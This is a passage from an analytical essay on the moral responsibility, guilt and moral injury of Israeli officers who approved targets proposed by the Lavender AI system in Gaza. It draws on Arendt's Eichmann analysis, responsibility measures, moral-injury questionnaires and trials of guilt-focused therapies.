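An approver may also say, as one *NAZA* speaker did, that somebody else would have done it if he had refused. If so, refusing might have saved nobody. But Zhao points out that Lee Harvey Oswald would still have caused President Kennedy's death even if another gunman would have shot Kennedy had Oswald not done so. Likewise, the approver still approved the man as a target, and if he was at fault, guilt is still fitting.

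The Lavender officers seem closest to the row in which the approver knows about the errors and risks a reprimand. Sources knew of the 10% figure, and being shouted at is milder than a threat of prison. However, outsiders don't know what would have happened to an officer who refused. Some officers may also have had more control earlier, when they still made fuller checks. An officer who later had no time to check may therefore have helped to create that situation, which would be indirect control in Carlsson's sense.

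Guilt can be fitting even when no one was killed by mistake. Suppose the officer who skipped the check was lucky and the man was a militant after all. The officer has no wrongful death to regret, but Wolf would say he is as blameworthy as if the man had not been a militant.

### What guilt is evidence of

Lasting guilt is good evidence that an approver sees himself as part of what happened. It also usually shows that he cares about the people who died, or at least about not having been the one who killed them. According to Research in Estonia (2026), the researcher Heidy Meriste explains guilt about harm a person caused without fault as a kind of "moral sorrow" about what one has contributed to the world, which she distinguishes from angry self-blame. An innocent approver who feels this sorrow is not confused about his innocence.

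The word "guilt" is therefore a poor guide to responsibility on its own. Zhao treats agent-regret as a kind of guilt, while Wojtowicz treats the two as distinct, and an officer answering a questionnaire is unlikely to have considered the question. He also cannot always tell the two feelings apart by introspection. Wolf thinks that when a faulty act causes harm, they merge into one state that nobody can divide. An approver who was partly to blame, as many probably were, may be unable to say how much of his distress is guilt in the strict sense.

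What an officer feels guilty about is more informative than the fact that he feels guilty. The officer who added some 1,200 names to the tracking programs had second thoughts that identify an act, a choice and a doubt, which an investigator could examine. The officer who listened to the two sisters and then learned that the strike had killed them but not their father could truthfully say that he felt terrible, and this alone would not reveal whether he had been careless. If he added that he had doubted whether the father was home and had said nothing, that would be evidence of fault. The evidence would be his report of what he knew, which he could give without feeling anything.

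Even sincere reports of guilt need checking, because a person who feels guilty may exaggerate what he could have known or done. Elvis Presley sincerely felt guilty about his stillborn twin, though he was not responsible for the death. An investigator would need records showing who saw the system's error rate, when they saw it, and what happened to officers who objected.

An approver's guilt is also no evidence about anyone else's share of the blame. He can be rightly ashamed of signing while the commander who lowered the threshold is far more to blame. The commander knew that a lower threshold would put more of the wrong men on the list and, unlike the approver, had the power to change it. The argument from guilt leaves responsibility with the approver, as if there were a fixed amount of it and his feelings showed who held it.

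## What the absence of guilt shows about responsibility

One speaker in *NAZA* recalled that his commander offered to bring in a psychologist to help the soldiers with any moral qualms, but "there was really no need". Another said he would oversee air strikes he knew would kill entire families, then go out with friends in Tel Aviv in the evening. In *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot*, Reiff (2026) takes such remarks as evidence that these soldiers did not see Palestinians as human. A commander might take them as evidence that his men had nothing to feel guilty about. Either could be right about a particular man, because there are at least five reasons an approver might feel no guilt.

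### Five reasons for feeling nothing

An officer who feels no guilt about a strike he approved may have done nothing wrong. Suppose he spends several hours on the evidence that a man is planning attacks, finds it sound, and is right. He would have no reason to feel guilty. If the evidence was misleading in a way that no check could have revealed, agent-regret might be apt, but he still would not be to blame. He is blameless because he took care, and he would be just as blameless if he lay awake over the strike every night.

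He may believe that a wrong act was justified, as the soldiers who told Levi-Belz that marking houses "seemed right" evidently did at the time. Whether a sincere mistake excuses him depends on how much a person must know to be blameworthy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, he might have to know that the act was wrong all things considered, be aware of the features that made it wrong, or only be capable of such awareness. An approver who knows that he has spent 20 seconds on a man, and that the man's family will probably die with him, is aware of those features however good he thinks the cause is. Only the first requirement would excuse him, and it would also excuse most sincere fanatics.

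Someone who approves a strike may never learn what happened. Finding out later that it killed the wrong man can't change how blameworthy he was when he approved it, though it should change what he does next. Michael Zimmerman goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. He holds that even consequences a person foresaw don't make him more blameworthy, but only give him more things to be blamed for.

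Not learning a strike's outcome can still matter, because it affects what an approver could have known when he signed the next name. If the army never tells him about mistakes, he might reasonably go on trusting the list. But if he never wondered whom his strikes had killed, the dispute between Zimmerman and Sher over culpable ignorance applies to him too. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes a view on which ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern, and never wondering about the dead looks like such a lack.

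Routine may have dulled B., as Renic and Schwarz fear. *Military AI and the Illusion of Authority* (Weirich, 2024), which blamed B.'s relief on alienation, adds that people tend to stop inquiring once they have a clear, quantified answer. One Lavender officer remembered that "everything was statistical, everything was neat". Weirich nevertheless insists that the people who carry out the violence choose to do so. An officer's unease may fade between his first day and his tenth, but that doesn't make the strikes more acceptable. Whoever set the pace shares the blame for his numbness, but he is still to blame too.

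An officer who feels no guilt may come to feel it later. Levi-Belz has met people whose distress began only when they had a child. If an officer realises in 2031 that he did wrong in 2023, he was as much to blame during the eight years when he felt no guilt as afterwards.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. Someone might start out sure that the strikes are justified, stop thinking about them after a few hundred names, and feel terrible a decade later. An officer is free of blame only if he did nothing wrong, and reporting that he feels fine doesn't establish that he did nothing wrong.

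### Arendt on Eichmann

The political theorist Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) is the best-known source for the idea that blame does not depend on the wrongdoer's feelings. Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, said at his 1961 trial that he had never killed anyone and could be accused only of "aiding and abetting". According to Arendt, he remembered perfectly well that he would have had a bad conscience only if he had failed to carry out his orders.

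The judges concluded that Eichmann was lying because they assumed a normal man must have known that such acts were criminal. Arendt thought they had missed the real difficulty. Half a dozen psychiatrists had certified him as normal, and she could find no motive beyond an unusual eagerness for promotion. He spent months telling a police interrogator, a German Jew, why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel and why this was not his fault. She wrote that he "never realized what he was doing", although he knew the facts, and called this "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished from stupidity.

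Arendt still thought Israel was right to hang Eichmann. She wrote the speech she wished the judges had made, in which they tell him that they are concerned with what he did and not with his inner life, and that guilt and innocence before the law are "of an objective nature". Eichmann had said that almost anyone could have taken his place. In Arendt's speech, the judges answer that there is an "abyss" between what he did and what others might have done.

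In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Hannah Arendt compares a functionary who excuses himself by saying that anyone else could have done his job to a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says that somebody had to commit the expected number of crimes. An approver could make almost the same plea, since about ten names in every hundred would be wrong whoever signed them.

Hardly anyone thinks that Eichmann's clear conscience, if he had one, made him less guilty, so a clear conscience can't be enough to remove blame. His case is useful because it is so extreme, but his deeds were very different from those of an officer in Gaza. Eichmann sent people to their deaths because they were Jews, while the officer may sincerely believe that a name on his list belongs to an enemy fighter.

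Arendt was discussing legal guilt, but the same reasoning applies to moral blame. Suppose two officers approve the same names with the same knowledge and the same freedom to refuse, and only one of them feels guilty. If blame required feeling guilty, the callous one would be innocent. An army could even clear its soldiers of wrongdoing by giving them the distress-preventing drug that Parry and Easton imagine. Feeling guilty doesn't remove blame either. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Why ‘NAZA’ terrifies Israel's liberal elite*, criticises an old Israeli ritual called "shoot and cry", in which feeling bad about violence is supposed to redeem it.

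Arendt may have misjudged Eichmann. According to a review in The American Interest (2014), the historian Bettina Stangneth concludes that Arendt expected to find a thoughtless man and that Eichmann fooled her. The reviewer objects to claims that this "shatters" Arendt's argument. Before his capture, Eichmann had long recorded conversations with Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi journalist. NFCT's synopsis of *The Devil's Confession*, a documentary about the recordings, describes him as boasting of his role in planning and carrying out the genocide. If that was the real Eichmann, he belongs with those who believe that a wrong act was justified. He would be no less guilty, but a poor example of thoughtlessness.

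### People who could not grasp the wrong

Arendt's account also supports a serious objection. She wrote that criminals like Eichmann act in circumstances that make it "well-nigh impossible" for them to know or feel that they are doing wrong. Blaming someone for failing to recognize a wrong he could not have recognized seems unfair.

Philosophers discuss this as the moral competence condition on responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in *Moral Responsibility*. In the standard example, from Susan Wolf, a dictator's son named JoJo grows up admiring his father and becomes just as cruel. JoJo does what he wants and approves of his own values, but his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with them. Wolf thinks he is not responsible for his cruelty. An approver like JoJo would be less blameworthy because of this inability, not because he felt no guilt.

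Israeli intelligence officers are not much like JoJo. Before October 2023, the army they served in bombed militants at home only if they were senior, and had what Levi-Belz called a very rigid idea of acceptable collateral damage. An officer who could apply those standards in September could presumably still understand them in November. The commander who offered his soldiers a psychologist also thought they might have moral qualms, so soldiers in the unit could have encountered the idea that there was something to have qualms about.

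The objection is a stronger reason to blame some approvers less. In 1956 Israeli forces killed residents of the Arab village of Kfar Kassem who were breaking a curfew they apparently did not know about. An Israeli court ruled that soldiers must disobey an order if its unlawfulness flies over it "like a black flag". It convicted the killers, but Arendt notes that they received fairly short prison terms because they had acted on orders. She also points out that a soldier recognises a black flag by its contrast with the orders he usually gets. A conscript who joined a targeting team after the 20-second check had become normal would have seen little contrast. According to Reiff, the film's interviewees never saw anyone refuse an order, so the conscript would also have had no example to follow.

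Arendt thought that Eichmann failed to think. In *Perception, Empathy, and Judgment*, Vetlesen argues that moral judgement also depends on perception and empathy, and that this is where Eichmann fell short. Vetlesen's account fits approvers who see a name, a rating and an estimate of deaths. One of the *NAZA* speakers said he gave the Palestinians he killed "zero" consideration, and a list gives a person little reason to do otherwise. A targeting system that hides the people it proposes as targets may therefore reduce the blame of whoever signs, and increase the blame of whoever designed it that way. The officer who heard a crying baby and a man talking to his wife before he cleared the strike cannot use this defence, because he had perceived them.

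Some people are reluctant to judge approvers at all because they suspect they would have done the same. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, Arendt argues that this reluctance hides a suspicion that nobody is a free agent. She also observes that a judge can think "there, but for the grace of God, go I" and still rightly convict a murderer. The thought is a reason to sympathize with a frightened or grieving conscript, but it doesn't change how much he is to blame.

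### When detachment is accurate

An approver might feel detached because he really did contribute very little. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) offers a way to measure this. It defines a person's share of causal responsibility as H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will decide and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine recommended. The share is 1 if his decisions are independent of the machine's advice and 0 if the advice completely predicts them.

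An officer who approved every name on Lavender's list and no others would score 0, so B.'s remark that he had "zero added value" would be literally correct.

Douer and Meyer also tested whether people can judge their own contribution. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors, sorting rectangles into sound and defective items by height while a classifier showed a red or green light. Each student had either an easy or a hard version of the task and worked with both a good classifier and a poor one. Afterwards they rated how much they had contributed. Students with the hard version rated their contribution at 2.5 out of 7 with the good classifier and 4.3 with the poor one. Overall, the ratings closely matched what the students had contributed.

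This supports taking a detached approver at his word, but two of the results call for caution. The students' ratings depended most on how good they thought the classifier was, and less on what they had actually contributed. An officer who hears that a list is 90% accurate may feel unnecessary for that reason alone, and he will be mistaken if the figure is wrong. The students with the hard task and the good classifier also trusted themselves too much. Their measured share was 46% when the best strategy called for 12%, and they would have done better to copy the light. People can therefore feel that they contribute little and still overestimate how useful they are.

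The bigger problem is that a small causal share does not imply a small moral one, a distinction Douer and Meyer make themselves. Suppose 10% of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak were there by mistake, and one officer caught every error. If each of Gaza's 2.3 million residents counts as a case that both the software and the officer decide, the officer's causal share would be only about 7%, because the software's decisions would still predict nearly all of his. Yet he would have kept 3,700 people from being approved as targets. The share of an officer who approved everyone on the list would be only seven points lower.

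The formula also doesn't account for why someone scored 0. An officer who had no time to check and one who had hours but stopped looking could both truthfully say that they added nothing, but the second is to blame for it. Even the first is responsible for continuing if he knew about the errors and could have refused.

### What the questionnaires miss

The main questionnaires for moral injury largely identify people who already think that they or others did wrong, or who feel betrayed, so surveying an army's approvers may not settle whether they are responsible.

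The Moral Injury Events Scale consists of nine statements that people rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). *Negative Posttrauma Cognitions Mediate the Association Between Morally Injurious Events* quotes some of them, including "I acted in ways that violated my own moral code or values" and "I feel betrayed by leaders who I once trusted". An approver who trusts his commanders and is convinced that the strikes were right will strongly disagree with both. So will one who stopped thinking about the strikes months ago, or one who had good reason to approve every name.

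The newer scales measure symptoms better, but they have the same problem at an earlier step. The Moral Injury Outcome Scale begins with experiences that "went against your moral code or values" and have troubled the person in the past month, according to *Association of potential morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms*. Someone who considered the strikes morally right has no such experience to report.

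People who report no troubling event on the Moral Injury and Distress Scale skip its 18 items about guilt and other reactions. Griffin and colleagues started with 1,232 people and analysed 645. Of those excluded, 279 gave unusable answers and about 300 reported no such event. Most of the 300 probably had nothing to report, but they would also include anyone who had done something terrible and thought it was fine. The 74.7% with minimal symptoms are therefore a share only of those who described an event. Skipping the items is reasonable in a tool for finding people who want help, since a clinician can't treat distress that a patient doesn't have. But it is misleading to use a low score as evidence that someone has a clear conscience or did nothing wrong.

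The Moral Injury Events Scale asks about both events and distress, so its scores can also hide the difference between them. *Veterans' positive parenting practices and satisfaction over time* averages the answers to four statements about a person's own conduct, two on what he did or failed to do and two on how much it troubles him. An officer who strongly agrees that he violated his moral code, and strongly disagrees that this troubles him, averages 3.5. So does an unsure officer who answers two statements with a 3 and two with a 4. The survey should be able to identify the first officer, who admits wrongdoing but is not troubled by it.

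Reading the answers separately would help with him, but not with an approver who doesn't think he violated anything. An interviewer might do better. *Mapping moral injury*, published in September 2026, introduces a clinical interview for military personnel, but the interview is based on the usual definition, so it too depends on what the person already believes.

An interviewer trying to learn whether an officer has a clear conscience or has suppressed his guilt would have to start with the facts: how many names he approved in an hour, what he knew about the errors, and whether he ever refused a name. She could then ask whether he would accept an enemy officer using the same check on a list of his own neighbours. If he said yes and could explain why, he would probably believe what he says about the strikes. If he said no, he might have a good reason for treating the cases differently, or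 he might be noticing the problem for the first time.

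## Whether to ease the guilt or answer it

A therapist treating an officer who can't sleep because of the names he approved has to form some view of whether he did wrong. If his guilt is mistaken, she can help him see that. If it is warranted, arguing him out of it would mean persuading him of something false, and she might do better to help him make up for what he did. The main therapies differ in which approach they favor. Researchers have tested them mostly on American veterans and Marines, and no known trial has tested any of them on people who approve targets.

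### Correcting the guilt

Cognitive processing therapy is one of the two most widely used treatments for PTSD in the American forces. The patient and therapist look for "stuck points", the beliefs that keep the patient suffering, and the therapist questions them. A soldier who fired on a car and killed a family may believe that he should have known who was inside. The therapist might ask what he could see at the time, and he may realise that he is judging himself by what he learned afterwards, an error called hindsight bias.

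Trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy focuses on guilt and takes only six sessions. In *Treating Guilt and Shame Resulting from Trauma and Moral Injury*, Norman, one of the therapy's developers, lists four common errors that the psychologist Edward Kubany and colleagues identified: hindsight bias and the beliefs that one had no justification, was solely or mostly responsible, and did wrong on purpose.

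An approver could be making all four errors and still be partly right. It is hindsight bias for him to think he should have recognised a particular stranger, but not to think he should have expected some wrong names on the list. Although he never meant to kill a stranger, he deliberately signed without looking any further.

*A clinical trial comparing trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy (TrIGR)* (2022) randomly assigned 145 veterans who felt guilty about an event in Iraq or Afghanistan either to this therapy or to supportive sessions whose content the patients chose. Guilt fell in both groups, but much more with the guilt therapy. Half of the patients in that group no longer met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 14% of the others, though their quality of life did not change. A later analysis, *Changes in guilt cognitions mediate the effect of trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy*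 (2024), traced the improvement in PTSD and depression to changes in what patients believed about their guilt, not to reduced avoidance. Researchers at UC San Diego have registered a trial to test whether this short therapy works as well as cognitive processing therapy.

Norman found that many patients were wary of letting go of guilt even after examining these beliefs. Some asked, "what would stop me from doing it again?" The last sessions therefore help them find other ways to live by the values their guilt expressed. For a veteran who will never return to Iraq, the question is mostly about his character, but it is more practical for an approver who will soon be approving targets again.

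### Finlay's objection

The psychologist Lisa Finlay criticised the corrective approach in a 2015 paper. According to the summary in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Contextualizing Moral Emotions*, she pointed to a motto common among practitioners of cognitive processing therapy, "guilt is a feeling, not a fact". She argued that treating guilt as a faulty interpretation makes it the individual soldier's problem, so society never has to reckon with the war it sent him to fight.

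Other clinicians share part of this worry. Williamson, Kothari and colleagues note in *Moral injury prevention and intervention* (2025) that therapies designed to update inaccurate beliefs may not suit people whose self-blame is justified. Scientific American goes further and suggests that unaddressed guilt may be one reason so many veterans drop out of standard PTSD treatment or still have the diagnosis at the end. That is speculation, since people also drop out because of work, travel and the pain of discussing a trauma.

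The evidence on whether guilt interferes with standard treatment is mixed. Norman cites a study in which patients with more guilt at the start improved less, and others in which guilt outlasted the other symptoms. An article published by the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies reports that military patients' initial guilt did not predict how much their PTSD improved. These patients had received either prolonged exposure, which involves repeatedly revisiting the trauma, or a therapy that does not discuss the trauma at all. The article also cites earlier studies in which cognitive processing therapy reduced guilt more than exposure did. A likely reason standard treatments relieve some guilt, according to *Moral Injury and PTSD*, is that the beliefs behind it are often at least partly inaccurate.

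These replies address the charge that the therapy doesn't work, but Finlay's objection would hold even if it worked perfectly. Suppose two officers leave treatment with the same low guilt score. One has stopped blaming himself for things he could not have known, and the other now excuses a reckless decision as "the fog of war". The trials measured how people felt and functioned, and by those measures both officers are equally successful cases. Guilt reduction can be defended only if therapists are trying to help patients judge their part accurately, which is the stated aim of the 2022 therapy. To do that, therapists must be prepared to conclude that some of the guilt is accurate.

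She also needs the facts, which may be hard to get with approvers. The threshold in force that day and the number of errors in the list are likely to be secret, and without them she can't tell whether "I should have known" is a distortion.

### Dividing the blame for one strike

When a patient believes he was solely responsible for a harm, therapists often ask him to list everyone who contributed and give each a percentage of the blame, leaving himself until last. Suppose an officer approved a man as a target who turned out to be a civil defence worker, and the bomb killed the man and his family. The officer begins therapy feeling that it was 90% his fault. In the invented figures below, the third column shows how he might divide the blame after making the list, and the fourth rates each person separately, so the ratings don't have to add up to a set total.

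| Who | What they did | Share of 100% | Blame from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Lowered the threshold to get more names, knowing that this would add errors | 40% | 9 |
| Data analysts | Counted civil defence workers as militants when they trained the software | 15% | 5 |
| Software designers | Built a system that gave officers a rating but no reasons | 15% | 4 |
| Pilot | Bombed the house he was given, with no means of checking who lived there | 10% | 1 |
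| Approver | Signed after 20 seconds, knowing that about one name in ten was wrong | 20% | 6 |

Making the list helps him somewhat. He sees that the man was on the target list because of decisions other people had made months earlier. He also has to say exactly what his own part was, so "I killed that family" becomes "I kept signing at a speed I knew was too fast", which is less crushing and more accurate. If he has been angry without knowing at whom, he can now direct that anger at a commander.

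The percentages are the weak part of the exercise. Suppose he learns that a second officer made the same 20-second check on the same man. If that officer also deserves 20 points, the total comes to 120, and scaling it back to 100 cuts the first officer's share to under 17%, though he did nothing different and knew nothing more. By this arithmetic, an army could make each officer less guilty by requiring more signatures. If the data analysts instead turn out to be blameless, redistributing their 15 points proportionally raises the officer's share to almost 24%, although he has done nothing worse.

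Blame doesn't work this way, because it depends on what each person knew, did and could have done. When three men beat somebody to death together, nobody thinks each is guilty of a third of a murder. In the example, the officer might have prevented the whole strike by refusing, and the commander might have prevented it by leaving the threshold alone. The same problem arises with Riesen's panel of eleven voters.

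Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total the way compensation does. If the army owes the surviving relatives $100,000, whatever one party doesn't pay, another must. But the commander can rate 9 out of 10 for blame without the officer's rating falling to 1. A therapist could keep the list of people responsible and drop the percentages.

Even then, the commander will never hear about his 9. The exercise can correct the officer's picture of who was responsible, but it is private, so nobody with power over the next strike learns anything from it. Finlay had a similar concern.

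### Working towards amends

Adaptive disclosure assumes that some self-blame is valid. Brett Litz, whose 2009 paper broadened the idea of moral injury, developed the therapy with colleagues for service members and veterans. They call it a "yes–and" approach, in contrast to the "yes–but" of therapies that answer guilt by putting it in context. The therapist accepts that the patient did something wrong, then works with the patient on what to do about it.

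The patient imagines telling a compassionate moral authority, such as a trusted relative, what he did, and then says aloud how that person would respond. The imagined person typically expresses alarm and disappointment, but also tells him that he has done good things and should repair what damage he can. Homework might include volunteering or looking after people in need. A newer version of the treatment adds letter writing, including to the people harmed, and meditation that cultivates compassion.

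*Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy* (Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues, 2021) compared the original version of adaptive disclosure with a form of cognitive processing therapy in 122 Marines and sailors, fewer than the planned 200 or so. PTSD severity fell by almost the same amount in both groups. The trial was meant to show that adaptive disclosure was no worse, and it only just did so, because the margin of error reached 9.44 points on the PTSD scale and the preset limit was ten. Only three therapists took part, each giving one kind of treatment, so one of the two therapies depended on a single therapist's skill.

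The newer version of adaptive disclosure did slightly better against a different comparison. *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) assigned 174 veterans with PTSD related to loss or moral injury to 12 sessions of either adaptive disclosure or present-centred therapy, which helps people solve everyday problems without discussing the trauma. Adaptive disclosure improved daily functioning a little more and PTSD symptoms somewhat more, but the advantage was gone at the three- and six-month follow-ups. Only 84 veterans completed the six-month assessment, so a small lasting benefit would have been hard to detect.

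The newest trial is the most relevant to approvers. Maguen, Gloria and colleagues (2026), in *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War*, studied 100 veterans with PTSD who were distressed about killing or felt responsible for someone's death. Some had not killed anyone, and Angelo (2026), in *Treating Moral Injury*, mentions medics who could not save a patient. Patients who worked on killing, self-forgiveness and moral repair improved more than the present-centred group on one of the two main measures of functioning (by 3.5 points on a disability scale that runs to 30) but not on the other. Their PTSD and moral injury symptoms also improved more, and the PTSD gains held at six months. The trial used ten sessions, whereas an earlier version had six to eight, which some clinicians thought might be too few, according to *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to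 Treatment*.

An approver would find parts of this work difficult. He could write to the people harmed only if he knew that there were any, and he might know only which house was hit. If he fears prosecution, he has good reason not to write the letter. The patient also chooses who will judge him, and the therapist asks for someone forgiving, which is a little too convenient. Sussman's lorry driver needed an answer from the child's parents. The grandfather an officer imagines as his judge lost nobody in the strike, and an afternoon of volunteering in Tel Aviv does nothing for a family in Gaza. These limits don't justify withholding the treatment, which is meant to help the patient live decently, but his recovery should not be confused with having answered for what he did.

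These therapies also fit poorly because they usually start from a particular event. Acampora and colleagues cite Tyler Boudreau, a former Marine who traces his moral injury to the whole experience of occupying Iraq in 2004 rather than to any one incident. Many approvers would probably be in his position. A man who approved dozens of names a day may only be able to describe his working routine when asked for the worst moment.

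### What armed forces were preparing in 2026

Armies can also try to prevent the injury, though Williamson and colleagues describe research on prevention as still at an early stage. In early September 2026, some chaplains serving with US Army Europe and Africa attended a small conference on the moral and spiritual effects of AI in war. Campbell reports that it covered the dissociation that can come with flying drones through a video headset and the risk that automated systems leave troops less time to think about the moral consequences of their actions. Chaplains may be the first people an approver talks to, but Williamson and colleagues found that the benefits of spiritual treatments were inconsistent and did not always last.

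Israel has the larger clinical effort. *Treating PTSD During Ongoing War* (Shental, 2026) describes a military clinic that opened in May 2024 and has treated 1,600 soldiers. The clinic uses two moral injury questionnaires, and soldiers who reported morally injurious experiences had worse PTSD symptoms at the start and at later follow-ups. The published results do not separate soldiers by job. If the clinic recorded what its patients did in the war, comparing intelligence staff with infantry would provide better evidence on approvers than anything now available.

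The clinic works closely with commanders, and around 70% of its patients kept serving. Soldiers who stayed in touch with their units had fewer symptoms later, although this may partly be because people who are doing badly tend to withdraw. For an approver who says his commanders misled him, that contact could add to his distress. A clinic that aims to return soldiers to duty is also in an awkward position if a patient's guilt is a reasonable objection to that duty.

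In *Killing, living with killing and moral injury*, Lambert (2024) asked whether the British army prepares people to live with killing as well as to kill. Lambert, a lieutenant colonel with years of combat flying in Afghanistan, interviewed 15 veterans, including 12 former attack-helicopter aircrew and two intelligence specialists. He wants the forces to deal with perceived betrayal, hold their own culture to account and teach people about moral injury before they deploy. He is also concerned about "normalised deviance", in which a breach of standards becomes routine. Something similar happened when the Lavender officers stopped making fuller checks once the software seemed reliable.

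Williamson and colleagues also recommend discussing a job's moral dilemmas frankly in advance, since feeling unprepared is a risk factor. But they note that people affected by moral injury often cope by telling themselves that they acted for the greater good. Training that taught approvers to tell themselves this in advance might protect them from warranted guilt as well as mistaken guilt.

### If the trouble is lack of control

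Counselling and training do not change the approval procedure. If Kirkpatrick is right that nominal responsibility without real control can injure people, an army should change the job. It could give approvers more time, tell them what happened after they approved a target, and protect them when they refuse. No known study has tested any of these measures on approvers.

Giving approvers more time is the simplest change and the most demanding. Moving from 20 seconds to ten minutes per name would take 30 times as many working hours, so the army would need far more staff or would have to bomb far fewer people. The extra time would also be useless without more evidence to examine, since ten minutes with the same voice recording is no better than 20 seconds.

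Feedback could help an approver judge how far to trust the list. If an inquiry into last week's strikes found that 20 names in 100 were wrong rather than ten, he would have a reason to slow down or stop. It could also hurt him, as learning of a mistake hurt Bennet Miller. An army might start with error rates for each batch of names and let officers choose whether to hear about individual families. Prompt feedback would reach the approver while he can still change what he does next, rather than ten years later, when he can only regret his approvals.

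Israeli officers already have a formal right to refuse, if the defence official who said that any officer can halt a strike is correct. To protect that right, the army would have to ensure that officers aren't penalized for refusing, which it could check by comparing the promotions of officers who refuse with those of officers who don't. A refusal would also have to stop the strike until somebody had examined the evidence properly. If the decision just passed to another officer, refusing would spare the first officer's conscience, but the target could still be killed.

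The parcel-drone experiment is a reason to be cautious about introducing this right by itself. Having a second available action made people feel more responsible but did not improve their decisions. An approver who gains the right to refuse, but still has only 20 seconds and a voice to judge by, might likewise feel more guilt without catching any more mistakes. He also could no longer excuse himself by saying he had no right to refuse.
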